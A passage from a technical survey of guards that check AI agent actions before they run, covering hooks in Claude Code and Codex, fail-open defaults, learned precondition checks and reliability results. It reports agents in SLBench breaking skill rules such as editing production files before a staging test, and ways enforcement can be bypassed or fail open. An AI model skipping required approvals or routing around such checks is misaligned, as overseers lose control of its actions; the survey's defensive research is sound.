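Althoubi's main design proposal is a gate with two tiers. A failed name or syntax check blocks the command, while a suspicious option lets it run with a warning. On the portal, "the attachment list is empty" could block step 4, while "the page still displays a spinning icon" could produce a warning, since the icon may belong to something else.

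The case for warnings is stronger when errors are rare. Four out of five commands in the test are invalid, far more than a competent agent would produce. Suppose instead that an agent writes 1,000 commands, 50 of them invalid, with the same mix of errors. The exact checks would block 25 of the invalid commands and none of the valid ones. The option check would flag about 23 of the other 25, along with about 67 valid commands. If it blocked commands instead of warning about them, roughly three quarters of the commands it blocked would be valid.

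A warning helps only if the agent reads it and reconsiders, and Althoubi leaves testing these guards in working agents to later research. The errors are also artificial, and a small trial with 42 commands from a Claude model produced no invalid ones, so it gives no estimate of how many real mistakes the verifier would catch. Even the exact checks have exceptions. The syntax check rejects unfinished fragments and the program lookup misses shortcuts that the user has defined, so Althoubi recommends abstaining in those cases.

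The check first needs a single slower pass to read each tool's help text. After that, the median check takes 2.55 milliseconds, so an agent can run one before every command.

### Naming the target by content or by position

Whether code can check an action also depends on how the action names its target. An agent can identify the code it wants to change by line number ("replace lines 40 to 52") or by quoting it ("replace this with that"). If somebody adds a line at the top of the file, the line numbers point to the wrong code, but the quotation still matches the right code.

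Althoubi tested 640 edits to 224 Python files by changing the indentation or shifting lines after the agent read a file but before its edit arrived. Not every change applies to every format, so the rows below don't all cover the same trials.

| How the edit names its target | Correct after the file changed | Silently wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, ignoring spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
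| Closest match to the quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Diff with surrounding lines | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

When lines had shifted by one, edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of the files and never raised an error. Edits that named a function went wrong 12.7% of the time even when nobody had changed the file, because some files contain two functions with the same name. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace failed often, but always with an error instead of a corrupted file, so the agent could read the file again and retry.

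Content anchoring is safe only if the program refuses ambiguous matches. When Althoubi had the program take the first match instead, 2.0% of the exact-quotation edits failed silently. Accepting the closest match is even riskier when one edit changes two places, because each quotation is then shorter. Of those edits, 39.3% failed silently.

Robust-Apply, Althoubi's guard for edits, combines these findings. It rejects a quotation that is too short and applies the edit if exactly one place matches, with or without the original spacing. Otherwise, it accepts the closest match only if its similarity is at least 0.90 and at least 0.20 higher than the runner-up's. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for the closest match alone.

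On the portal, a procedure can likewise store either "click at position (1686, 307)" or "click the button labeled Submit". Only the second gives a guard something to check. If the page has two buttons with that label, perhaps because a feedback form has appeared, the guard should not pick one.

### Asking a model about the screen

Some conditions are easy to recognize but hard to code. Checking that "the form looks complete" or "this is the page for travel expenses" might take dozens of rules, and a desktop program may not expose its internal state to a script at all. A model that reads images can check such conditions directly. ReUseIt, a system for reusable web workflows, asks a model questions about a screenshot.

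Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, combine both kinds of evaluator. Their system turns an agent's trace into a program that handles the fixed parts of a task in code and calls a vision model where the right action depends on the screen. One of its building blocks takes a condition in plain English, such as "menu shows Reload", and returns true or false, so the program can branch on the result. The model gets a screenshot and the accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen elements that screen readers also use.

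Before each step that changes something, a separate verifier checks the step's precondition. It gets the task, the planned action, the program's comment explaining the step, the current screen and the list of actions so far. It must answer with one word, "yes" or "no". Suh and colleagues examine the model's 20 most probable next tokens, compute how much of the probability belongs to "no", and block the step if that share reaches a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.2 and the share for "no" is 0.25, the verifier blocks the step even though "yes" is more likely.

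The designer has one number to adjust, the threshold. Lowering it catches more failures but causes more false alarms. The designer has to set it using examples with known outcomes, because a model's estimate of a 25% chance of failure may not mean that one run in four fails. When the verifier blocks a step, the system can pass the task to a general agent, run its learning process again or ask a person.

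Vision models are weaker on small details, which matter a lot in guards. *See, Think, Act* (2025) reports that agents still have difficulty recognizing from a screenshot whether a switch is on or off. "The submit button is enabled" is a similar predicate, because a disabled button may differ from an enabled one only by a shade of gray. A script can read the button's status from the page, so it should make that check whenever it has access.

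Asking the model a narrower question can help. The system in *GUI-Lens* (2026) marks the planned click on the screenshot and asks the model whether the mark is on the requested control, which helps prevent clicks on neighboring controls in a crowded window. But the same underlying model proposes and checks the click, so a misunderstanding that led it to propose the wrong click could also lead it to approve that click.

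A model can abstain too, if the designer gives it a way to. *OS-Themis* (2026) uses a vision model to judge steps an agent has already taken. Its prompt tells the model to answer "uncertain" and name the missing proof when the images are inconclusive. It also tells the model not to accept the agent's own account as proof without visual confirmation. Both instructions would suit a guard. On the portal, the agent's note "receipt attached" is weak evidence, because the agent wrote the same note on the day the banner intercepted its click.

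### Estimating the chance of failure

The evaluators described so far check whether a condition holds now. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates what is likely to happen next. It describes each moment of a run by a short list of predicates and counts how often one combination of their values follows another in old traces. These counts are used to build a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

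Suppose the expense agent's traces contain 50 moments at which a receipt was uploading. At the next step, the upload was still running 30 times, the receipt was attached 15 times, and the agent had submitted too early 5 times. Assume that an attached receipt always leads to a good claim. If h is the probability that a claim now in the uploading state will end well, then

h = 0.6h + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0,

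which gives h = 0.75. The first term is there because a claim that is still uploading faces the same odds again. ProbGuard steps in when this probability falls below a threshold, so it would act here at 0.9 but not at 0.7.

Before dividing, Wang and colleagues add 1 to the count of every move that the designer considers possible. The counts become 31, 16 and 6, and h falls slightly to 16/22, or 0.73. The adjustment matters more for a failure that never occurred in the traces, because the chain would otherwise give that failure a probability of zero. That would be the same mistake as assuming the false alarm rate is zero because no false alarms have been recorded.

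Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks, with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini and 30 traces per task. When the estimate fell below the threshold, ProbGuard either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt and let it continue.

| Response and threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
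| Stop below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest setting, stopping eliminated nearly all unsafe runs but also most of the useful work. The warning eliminated about two thirds of the unsafe runs and preserved four fifths of the completed tasks. The choice of fallback therefore affected the outcome as much as the estimate did.

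In a driving simulator, ProbGuard warned before every violation in seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, the average warning came 15.84 seconds ahead in one scenario but only 0.01 seconds ahead in another. The false alarm rate on safe drives was 0% at 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. Because even a moderate-sounding threshold can flag most safe drives, a designer has to test a threshold on successful runs before using it.

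The theory behind ProbGuard can guarantee that the estimated probability is close to the true one, but only with far more than the 30 traces the system had. Wang and colleagues calculate that an estimate within 0.1 of the true probability, with 95% confidence, would require between 185 and 1,016 traces for driving and between 530 and about 100,000 for the household tasks.

The chain also doesn't track anything that the predicates leave out. If the upload has already failed twice, a third failure may be likely, but the chain can't account for this unless "two failed uploads" is one of the predicates. Each added predicate can double the number of states, so the same traces provide less data about each state on average. Checking a condition is still fast. With the probabilities computed in advance, a check took less than 50 milliseconds for 32 states.

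A learned probability is useful when risk builds up over several steps or when a portal times out at random. It adds little to a script when the failure has a single visible cause, such as the banner.

### Leaving the check to the agent

A guard written as prose in a skill file works only if the agent acts on it. *SLBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents fail to do so, using 86 small test cases built from rules in public skills. Each case had a realistic request and a folder of files, and a program checked what the agent had done rather than what it reported. In one case, the skill required the agent to test in a staging environment before changing any production files.

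| Agent and model | Precondition cases failed |
|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 78.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.2% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 76.2% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 57.1% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 38.1% |

Chen and colleagues chose rules whose violation would do serious harm and wrote requests that tempt the agent to take shortcuts, such as "handle it end-to-end", so these are not failure rates for everyday work. The percentages suggest about 21 precondition cases, so one case moves a rate by nearly five points. Newer models may also do better. Many of the rules concern permission, such as waiting for an approval, and don't predict failure. Still, a guard written in prose depends on the same ability to notice a condition and act on it, and even the best combination failed more than a third of the time.

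Unclear writing was part of the problem. Chen and colleagues had three people read the original skill files for 12 selected cases, and the readers agreed on the safe action in every case. The researchers then rewrote the files to make the conditions stand out without changing the rules, and violations by Codex with GPT-5.5 fell from 11 of the 12 cases to 5. Only one of the three precondition cases improved. In another, the agent still edited the production files before the staging test.

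Another test used SLGuard, a prompt that has the agent list the skill's conditions before it starts and check the list before it finishes. SLGuard reduced the number of cases with violations from 11 to 4, but two of the three precondition cases still failed. With so few cases, the exact proportions mean little, but the results suggest that a skill's author should write conditions prominently and shouldn't rely on that where a mistake would be serious.

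The agent has more context than any other evaluator. It has the employee's request, the earlier steps and the current page, so it can judge a condition such as "this receipt belongs to this trip" that would be difficult to write as code.

### Hooks: code that runs before a tool call

For a guard to work even when the agent overlooks it, something outside the model has to run it. Agent programs now provide *hooks* for this purpose, which are checks that the program runs at fixed points in the agent's loop. According to Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks*, hooks always run, rather than relying on the model to choose to run them.

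In Claude Code, a "PreToolUse" hook runs after the model writes a tool call and before the program carries it out. The hook receives the tool's name and arguments. According to Anthropic's hooks reference, it can allow the call, refuse it, change the arguments or ask the user. If it refuses, Claude receives the reason, which can include a fallback such as "close the banner and try again". The hook doesn't automatically receive the state of a web page, so a guard for the portal would have to fetch the state itself.

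Hooks can also leave the decision to a model. A "prompt" hook sends the question to a Claude model, and an experimental "agent" hook starts a second agent that can read files for up to 50 turns before it decides. By default, a refusal from a prompt hook ends the agent's turn, so the agent can't try a fallback unless the hook's author sets an option to return the reason to the agent.

Authors can add an executable guard to a Claude Code skill by defining hooks in the header of the skill's file. The six standard fields of Agent Skills don't provide a place for one. The hooks start when someone invokes the skill and normally stay active for the rest of the session, so a guard for the "attach" step has to identify that step precisely, or it may interfere with later tasks. The research system SKILL.nb also makes its gates executable.

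OpenAI's Codex has a hook with the same name, and Snowflake offers one in its toolkit for building agents. As of May 2026, OpenAI's documentation page *Hooks* calls the hook "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary", because Codex can often do the same work through another tool. The hook also missed some shell commands, and Codex didn't yet run hooks that prompt a model. Incomplete enforcement is most serious for prohibitions, which the agent shouldn't work around.

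### When the check gives no answer

A check can crash, time out or fail because the page lacks an element it needs. Without a result, the system must either refuse the step by default, which engineers call "failing closed", or allow it by default, which they call "failing open".

The better default depends on the cost of each mistake. Let q be the chance that the step fails when the check has no answer, L the cost of that failure, and c the cost of a refusal, including the time for the fallback. Refusing is cheaper when

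q × L > c.

If a bad claim takes up an hour of the accounts department's time and a refusal takes up five minutes of the employee's, the agent should refuse whenever q is above one in twelve. When the agent is only opening a form, L is close to zero, so it can go ahead.

The agent should estimate q by counting the unanswered cases separately in its traces. It shouldn't use the ordinary failure rate, because a check often has no answer for the same reason the procedure is about to fail, such as when the page hasn't finished loading.

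Existing systems differ in what they do by default when a check fails or can't decide. Althoubi's option check admits a command when it has no list to compare with, while Robust-Apply refuses an uncertain edit. In Claude Code, a hook script that is missing, crashes or times out normally lets the call proceed. Exit code 2 blocks the call, but exit code 1, the usual signal for failure on Unix systems, lets it through unless the script also prints a valid refusal. Hook authors can change the default by setting "onFailure" to "block" for hooks that run a command or contact a web service. In Anthropic's toolkit for developers, a callback hook that times out blocks the call by default.

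According to the May documentation, Codex also failed open. When a hook returns "ask", Claude Code sends the question to the user, but Codex reported an error and continued the tool call. A guard moved from Claude Code to Codex could therefore let through calls that were meant to need human approval. Anthropic suggests testing a hook by removing its script and trying a harmless command.

A guard can also pass a question to another evaluator when the first can't answer it. If the script can't find the attach button, a vision model can look at the screenshot. If the model is uncertain, the agent can save the draft and ask the employee. Claude Code's prompt hooks accept only a yes or a no, so whoever writes one has to state in the prompt which answer the model should return when it can't tell.

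## How much more reliable do guards make learned procedures?

Researchers mostly measure reliability by the success rate, the share of runs that complete the task. Blocking a procedure that would fail raises this rate only if the fallback completes the task.

How much a guard improves reliability depends on the fallback. The agent succeeded on 70% of the 40 expense claims, and the banner guard would have stopped 8 claims that failed and 1 that succeeded. If the agent gave up on every stopped claim, its success rate would drop to 67.5%. If the fallback successfully completed three out of four of them, the rate would rise to about 84%.

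More generally, let s be the success rate without a guard, d the share of failures that the guard catches, a its false alarm rate, and r the chance that the fallback completes the task after a refusal. The success rate with the guard is then

s × (1 − a) + r × [(1 − s) × d + s × a].

Most published experiments add a guard and a fallback at the same time, so they measure d and r together. They show how much the two improve reliability in combination, but provide much less evidence about the effect of the guard alone.

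### Checks from failed runs, repairs from successful ones

*ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026; a different team from HASP's) describes a system that learns both parts for web tasks. It starts with a request, such as a search for a one-way economy flight. GPT-4o writes three variants of the task: one with new values, such as another city; one that needs a different tab or option, such as a round trip; and one on a different website. The agent then runs the original and each variant five times, which was enough in the paper's experiments to get at least one success. A flight search took about two and a half minutes, so the 20 runs take about 53 minutes in sequence, but they can run in parallel.

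The checks come from failed runs. GPT-4o searches the agent's messages for phrases such as "failed to" or "couldn't" and turns each failure into a rule of the form "before (or after) this action, ensure that this condition holds". Successful runs provide the plan of main steps and the fallbacks, which describe how the agent completed the same step in those runs. Both prompts exclude specific values, so a check learned from a flight to Paris also applies to a flight to Rome. On the expenses portal, one failed run might produce "before attaching the receipt, ensure that the attach button is clickable", and a successful run might add "close anything that covers the button and click again".

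This recipe has two gaps. The prompt used to write the checks includes only failed runs, so nobody counts how often a condition is also false in successful runs. The prompt also relies on the agent's own messages, so it will tend to miss silent failures.

When the agent reaches a guarded step in a later run, ReUseIt takes a screenshot and uses GPT-4o to check whether the condition holds. If the check fails, the agent repeats the step following the fallback instructions, up to three times. If the check still fails, the agent tells the user where it is stuck and why, and asks for guidance.

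The main test used fifteen randomly chosen tasks from a public web benchmark, along with variants of those tasks. One task was to list the first ten space images on archive.org.

| What the agent received | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 24.2% |
| The task and a successful trace | 41.4% |
| The task and a learned plan | 48.6% |
| A plan with checks but no learned fallbacks | 50.1% |
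| A plan with checks and learned fallbacks | 70.1% |

### Why the checks alone added so little

The full system beats the learned plan by 21.5 percentage points. Checks without the learned fallbacks, where the agent gets up to three attempts at its own repair, add 1.5 points, and the fallbacks add the other 20. The results for individual tasks suggest that the 1.5-point gain is noise. With checks but no fallbacks, the agent did better than with the plan on six tasks, worse on five and equally well on four. Adding the fallbacks then improved results on fourteen of the fifteen tasks.

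Liu and colleagues noticed that an agent without a learned fallback tended to repeat its first mistake. In one of their examples, the agent tries to add an adult to a hotel booking and clicks the plus sign next to "children". A check can show the agent that the number of adults is still wrong, but an agent that has misread the form once will probably click the same plus sign again.

In the formula's terms, r was close to zero, so even a high d would hardly have changed the success rate. The 50.1% therefore isn't evidence that the checks were bad at detecting failures. Stopping also counts as failure in a success rate, so an agent that notices it is stuck and asks for help gets the same score as one that books the wrong flight, although most travelers would prefer the first.

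The fallbacks might also have helped without the checks. "Open the passenger menu and use the plus sign next to adults" is good advice on the first attempt too. The experiment didn't test an agent that had this advice in its plan but no checks, so the 20 points can only be attributed to the checks and fallbacks together.

A smaller study compared the learned guards with repairs that people wrote. On six other tasks, the agent succeeded in 68.1% of runs with a learned plan. Six employees of a large company then each spent about half an hour finding the agent's mistakes in three of the tasks and editing the plans, which raised the rate to 73.5%. ReUseIt's workflows reached 86.5%. Several participants had also added checks and recovery tips, but as text in the plan, with no separate model checking at each step whether the condition held.

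The checks helped people follow what the agent was doing. In a study with nine users, seven found the messages from guarded runs helpful for understanding what had gone wrong, and two were neutral. Five were positive about the plan alone, one was neutral and three were negative.

### What could be inflating the 70%

In ReUseIt, GPT-4o operates the browser, writes the checks and answers them. In the main test, it also decides whether each run succeeded, based on the last three screenshots and the agent's answer. A person audited 45 of these verdicts and agreed with 35 (77.8%). The reported precision and recall imply that GPT-4o accepted 4 of the 16 real failures as successes and rejected 6 of the 29 real successes.

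Those errors may favor only the guarded versions of the agent. A guarded agent keeps working until GPT-4o accepts the screen, and then GPT-4o grades the screen, so any mistake it can't detect in a screenshot would pass both the guard's check and the grading. If the errors instead fell equally on all versions, they would shrink the differences between them, and the true gain would be larger than 21.5 points.

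The choice of tasks may also make the guards look more effective than they are. According to the introduction, the agent is tested on unseen variations, but the experiment's description mentions only one set of variants per task, the same set that produced the traces. If the agent was tested on those, part of the gain could come from practice on the same pages.

Extra attempts are a less likely explanation for the improvement. Unlike the baselines, the version without learned fallbacks had a rule that made it repeat a failed step, but it gained almost nothing from this. ReUseIt also checks both before and after steps, and no experiment removes only one kind of check, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from guards and how much from postcondition checks.

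### A refusal that gives way the second time

*SKILLSENTRY* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds guards to skills that already exist as text. One example is a skill for separating business cycles from long-term trends in economic data. An agent that had completed such a task before sometimes skipped the step that brings annual and quarterly figures to the same frequency. In another run, it smoothed quarterly data with a parameter of 100, which is meant for annual data, instead of the 1,600 the skill specifies.

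SkillSentry stores what it knows about a skill in a small formal language. For each step, the language has fields for:

- the steps that must come first;
- required tools and parameter values;
- patterns of tool calls that show that the step has happened;
- suggestions and warnings to give the agent when it reaches the step;
- patterns of tool calls associated with past failures, each with a reason.

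A separate field lists the steps the agent must complete before finishing. GPT-5.4 extracts this list, the order of steps and the requirements from the skill's text. It fills in the remaining fields by matching each tool call in the traces to a step and comparing successful runs with failed ones. If a pattern would discourage something that successful runs did, GPT-5.4 loosens or deletes it. If failed runs contain a risky action that no pattern covers, it adds one. Checking patterns against successful runs helps limit false alarms, and ReUseIt's check-writing prompt lacks this safeguard, but the check relies on a model's judgment rather than a count.

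A hook inspects each action before it runs. It blocks an action if an earlier step is missing, and it reports which step. It also blocks an action that matches a failure pattern and gives the reason, but it allows the action if the agent proposes it again. For example, a pattern for the parameter 100 would prompt the agent to check whether the data are quarterly. If they were annual, the agent could repeat the action, and the false alarm would have added one turn.

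Lu and colleagues took their skills from SkillsBench, a public set of 87 tasks with skills and automatic graders. They kept the 15 skills that all four combinations of agent and model had used successfully at least once in five tries. For each skill, they prepared eight versions of the task, each worded ten ways. SkillSentry learned from five versions, and the team tested it five times on the other three.

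| Agent and model | Skill only | No suggestions or warnings | No failure patterns | Guidance in the system prompt | Full SkillSentry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 57.2% | 60.0% | 63.6% | 69.3% | 74.1% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 66.1% | 69.2% | 71.9% | 76.8% | 81.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 60.4% | 62.7% | 66.1% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 66.8% | 69.3% | 72.1% | 76.8% | 80.5% |
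| Average | 62.6% | 65.3% | 68.4% | 73.5% | 77.7% |

The paper's headline improvement of 24.1% is relative. The absolute gain is 15.1 percentage points, from 62.6% to 77.7%, which means SkillSentry eliminated about two in five failures.

The success rate also varied less between repeated tests. Its standard deviation fell by 41.1%, from about 3.0 points to 1.8. Some of this follows from the higher success rate, since results vary less as the rate approaches 100%. But if runs were independent, the rise from 62.6% to 77.7% would reduce the standard deviation by only about 14%. A reasonable explanation for the rest is that the procedure steers every run through the same steps.

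Removing the failure patterns lowered the average by 9.3 points, which is the best available estimate of what guards learned from failures add to a system that has everything else. Removing the suggestions and warnings lowered it by 12.4 points. The two losses total 21.7 points, but the full system gained only 15.1 over the plain skill, so 9.3 points is not the guards' share of that gain. With the failure patterns but no suggestions, the agent gained 2.7 points, and with the suggestions but no failure patterns it gained 5.8. ReUseIt's results are similar in that stopping the agent helps little unless it is also told what to do instead.

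Both of these variants kept the hook's checks on step order and unfinished work. These checks closely resemble the preconditions in a triangle table, and nobody has measured what they contribute.

Putting all the guidance in the system prompt at the start produced 10.9 points of the 15.1-point gain. Lu and colleagues don't state whether the hook kept refusing actions in this variant. If it didn't, nearly three quarters of the gain came from better-written instructions, and the rest came from delivering and enforcing them at the right moment.

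It is hard to judge how well these results generalize to other skills. All four combinations could already use the 15 tested skills with some success, and a method that reduces inconsistency should work best on such skills. The 30 test requests per skill are three problems, each worded ten ways. However, guidance learned with one model raised another model's success by a relative 17.2% in the same agent, so much of the guidance must concern the task rather than one model's behavior.

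Measured reliability also depends on what counts as a failure. In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) audited the source code of SkillsBench and found graders with requirements that the task never mentions. One of these graders is for a skill that SkillSentry was tested on, analyzing protein data in a spreadsheet. It reads only stored results, so a workbook with correct formulas fails if it wasn't recalculated before saving. A guard learned from such failures predicts what the grader will reject, which may differ from what a user would reject. This matters little here, because SkillSentry gained only about 10 points on that skill, less than its average gain.

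### Checking one tool call at a time

A web workflow or a skill contains many steps, which makes it hard to see what any single check did. Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, tested guards on individual tool calls, with no stored procedure. Their benchmark, GuardianAgentBench, has 580 scenarios in areas such as email, calendars and customer service, with simulated tools. Before each call, three checks run at the same time:

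1. Are the arguments complete, in the right format and sensible in context?
2. Has the agent skipped a tool that it needed to use first?
3. Is the call relevant, or does it repeat work already done?

The second check would stop an agent from creating a calendar event without first looking for conflicts. If any check fails, the agent gets the reasons and may revise its plan up to twice. If the plan still fails, the system blocks the call and alerts a person.

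The checks raised the success rate of all six models tested, by 2.8 points (GPT-5.2 Pro) to 7.7 points (DeepSeek-V3.2). Safety instructions in the system prompt did less for every model. They changed the results of the three strongest models by less than half a point in either direction, but raised DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate by 5.5 points. Naik and colleagues also found that strong models fail mostly by leaving out a required call, and a general instruction to be careful doesn't identify the missing call.

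With the checks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 30 of the 151 scenarios it had failed without them, and failed in 2 of the 429 where it had succeeded. Because the agent is somewhat random, repeating a test always turns some failures into successes by luck, but luck should turn about as many successes into failures. It therefore can't explain much of the difference between 30 and 2.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran all three checks, and it had also written the scenarios and graded the results. Its grades agreed with people's in 56 of 60 cases, much more often than those of ReUseIt's judge did. The weaker agents in the test also received advice from a model that may be better than they are. The experiment lacks a fair comparison, which would give these agents the same number of calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the checks.

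### Rejecting a plan and repairing it

One experiment does add a gate and its repair loop separately. In *LatticeMind*, Vegh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that prepares physics calculations in linked stages, where a later stage may need a file from an earlier one. The agent first writes a contract that lists the stages and the files they exchange. Fixed rules written by people then check the whole project before the computationally demanding calculation starts. The procedures are new each time rather than learned, but the checks serve as guards.

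With the contract alone, the agent got 58.0% of runs right on 23 test cases, each repeated three times. A gate that only rejects faulty projects raised this to 79.7%, and sending rejected projects back for repair raised it to 100%. A version that skipped the advance checks and attempted repairs only after a failed calculation reached 71.0% and used about twice as many tokens per correct result.

The gate alone can't explain the middle figure. Rejecting a faulty project doesn't make it correct, so the success rate should have stayed at 58.0% or fallen. Something else must have changed at that stage, possibly through an automatic cleanup of the input files, which Vegh and colleagues credit with raising the share of valid inputs from 37.9% to 84.1%. The comparison between repairs before and after the calculation is easier to interpret. The later repairs began in 14 failed runs and fixed only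 5 of them, because by then the agent had often left out whole stages.

### Less room at the top

The models in these tests are mostly from 2025 and early 2026, and ReUseIt's GPT-4o is older. A better model makes fewer of the mistakes that a guard could catch, which makes 1 − s in the formula smaller. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested checks with a recent model, Claude Opus 5, on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of 361 tasks on a real desktop. Its agent, built at Huawei, scored 93.5%, compared with 83.4% for Anthropic's agent with the same model.

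Before it acts, the agent inspects the machine without changing anything. It looks for the files and settings that the task mentions, loads notes on the programs involved, and stops if it finds evidence that the task is impossible. After each action, it gets a new picture of the window and an indicator of whether the action went through. The team removed these features one at a time, testing each on groups of tasks where they expected it to matter.

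Without the tour, the agent completed 47 of 50 tasks instead of all 50. It still recognized all 14 tasks that were impossible. In two of the three tasks it failed, it had missed a convention in the notes, such as which folder "the current directory" refers to. In the third, it wrongly gave up on a task that was possible. Without the checks after each action, the agent completed 47 of 49 tasks instead of all 49, and neither failure was related to a missing check. However, it had to ask to see the screen much more often, which raised the estimated cost on image-editing tasks by 57%.

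Yu and colleagues ran each version once and treat differences of one or two tasks as ordinary variation. The comparison also calls for caution because the complete agent had a perfect score on both groups, so running it again unchanged could only match that score or lower it.

The table compares these experiments with AgentGuard, which gave the agent its rules only as text. *SKILL.nb* (2026) also reports the result for a version without checks before and after its steps, but presents it as a diagnosis of the system's components, not a causal estimate.

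| Study | What the guards protected | What the experiment changed | Success rate | Can the guard's share be isolated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, ReUseIt | Learned web workflows | Added checks, then learned fallbacks | 48.6%, 50.1%, 70.1% | Partly: 1.5 points for checks before and after steps, with unguided retries |
| Lu and colleagues, SkillSentry | Existing written skills | Added all guidance, then removed failure patterns | 62.6%, 77.7%, 68.4% | Partly: 9.3 points for failure patterns when everything else is present |
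| Naik and colleagues | Single tool calls | Added three checks with up to two retries | Up 2.8 to 7.7 points | No: checks and retries came together |
| Vegh and colleagues | New physics workflows | Added a gate, then repair | 58.0%, 79.7%, 100% | Doubtful: the gate's 21.7 points must include something else |
| Yu and colleagues | Desktop tasks | Removed the tour before acting | 100%, 94% | No: three tasks, one run, mostly missing notes |
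| Dai and Wang, AgentGuard | Coding tasks | Added learned rules as text | 21.7%, 35.0% | No: rules and suggested alternatives came together |

### How much could a perfect guard gain?

A guard on a whole procedure can help only where the procedure does harm, or where the agent has something better to fall back on. *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026) shows that such cases can be rare. The paper describes SkillApt, which learns when to use a skill from pairs of runs, one with the skill and one without. In 204 of 240 situations involving logic problems and medical calculations, both runs gave the right answer. In 23, only the run with the skill was right, in 7 only the run without it was right, and in 6 neither was. A perfect guard could therefore have corrected only 7 of the 240 answers, or about 3%.

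By the paper's own measure, SkillApt chose correctly in 117 of 152 situations, compared with 26 for a version that had data only from runs with the skill. Both versions solved 146 of 160 test problems, but SkillApt's better decisions reduced the average length from 1,815 tokens to 1,189.

Guards could help more in office work. Chalef and colleagues tested compiled skills with recent models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on a benchmark of business tasks. Depending on the model and its settings, the agent gained 73 to 94 tasks that it had mostly failed without the skills, and lost 14 to 32 that it had mostly passed. A guard that refused the skills on exactly the lost tasks would recover them. In separate experiments, *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that agents had misapplied or ignored a skill's guidance in 10.0% of the cases with skills. A guard could prevent some of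 the misapplied guidance, but refusing a skill would not help when an agent ignores good guidance.

Some of the losses will be due to chance, however, which a guard can't prevent. Chalef and colleagues ran each task three times with the skills and three times without. Zhang and Long calculate that with so few runs, SkillsBench can detect harm on a single task only if the skill lowers the success rate by roughly 24 to 30 percentage points. In their analysis of 8,769 recorded runs, 30 of 83 tasks showed a statistically significant gain from skills and none showed a significant loss.

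One simple gate skips the skill on any task where the agent already does well without it. In a replay of recorded runs, the gate appeared to add between 1.7 and 2.8 points. But it appeared to add even more, between 3.5 and 6.1 points, when the labels marking which runs had used a skill were shuffled, which removed any real effect. On runs that were not used to decide when to skip the skill, the gate produced no significant gain.

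A useless gate can look good in a replay if it chooses using the outcomes of the same runs that are used to score it. Suppose half of all runs succeed whether or not the agent uses a skill. Each task has one recorded run with the skill and one without, and the gate skips the skill if the run without it succeeded. In the replay, the gate skips the skill on half the tasks, and all of those count as successes because it skipped the skill only where the run without it had succeeded. It uses the skill on the other half, and half of those succeed. The gate appears to reach 75%, although no way of choosing between the two could do better than 50% on new runs.

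ReUseIt and SkillSentry avoid this trap because their guards acted in new runs.

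## When does a guard cost more than it saves?

A guard costs the agent a success whenever it blocks a run that would have worked and the fallback then fails. Whether the guard is worth having depends on how these losses compare with the failures it turns into successes. The comparison needs five numbers. The first three also appeared in the earlier formula for the success rate, under the letters s, d and a:

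- p, the procedure's success rate without the guard;
- t, the share of failing runs that the guard catches;
- f, the share of good runs that it blocks;
- a, the fallback's success rate on blocked runs that would have failed;
- b, the fallback's success rate on blocked runs that would have succeeded.

The earlier formula used a single success rate for the fallback. Using two rates, a and b, is more accurate. An obstacle that stops the procedure, such as an expired login, may also stop the fallback, so a is usually lower than b.

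Without the guard, a share 1 − p of runs fail. The guard catches t of them and the fallback completes a of those, which adds (1 − p)ta to the success rate. Of the share p that would have succeeded, the guard blocks f, and the fallback fails on 1 − b of those, which removes pf(1 − b). The net change is

(1 − p)ta − pf(1 − b).

Runs that the guard admits don't appear in the formula because their outcome stays the same.

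Suppose a guard catches 80% of failing runs and blocks 10% of good ones, and the fallback completes half of the failing runs it catches and 80% of the good runs it blocks.

| Per 1,000 runs | p = 0.90 | p = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that would fail | 100 | 30 |
| Failures caught | 80 | 24 |
| Caught failures that the fallback completes | 40 | 12 |
| Good runs blocked | 90 | 97 |
| Blocked good runs that the fallback loses | 18 | 19.4 |
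| Net change in successes | +22 | −7.4 |
| Correct refusals | 80 of 170 (47%) | 24 of 121 (20%) |

The guard adds 2.2 percentage points in the first case and removes about 0.7 in the second. Its error rates are the same in both, but the second case has fewer failures to catch and more good runs to block. With these numbers, the guard breaks even when the procedure succeeds 95.2% of the time. A guard that was useful when the procedure was new can therefore become harmful after someone fixes the procedure or a better model starts running it.

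A better model may also improve the fallback, which makes the guard more worthwhile. If b rose from 0.8 to 0.95, the guard would add 0.7 points at p = 0.97 instead of removing points. It makes sense to measure all five numbers again after a model upgrade.

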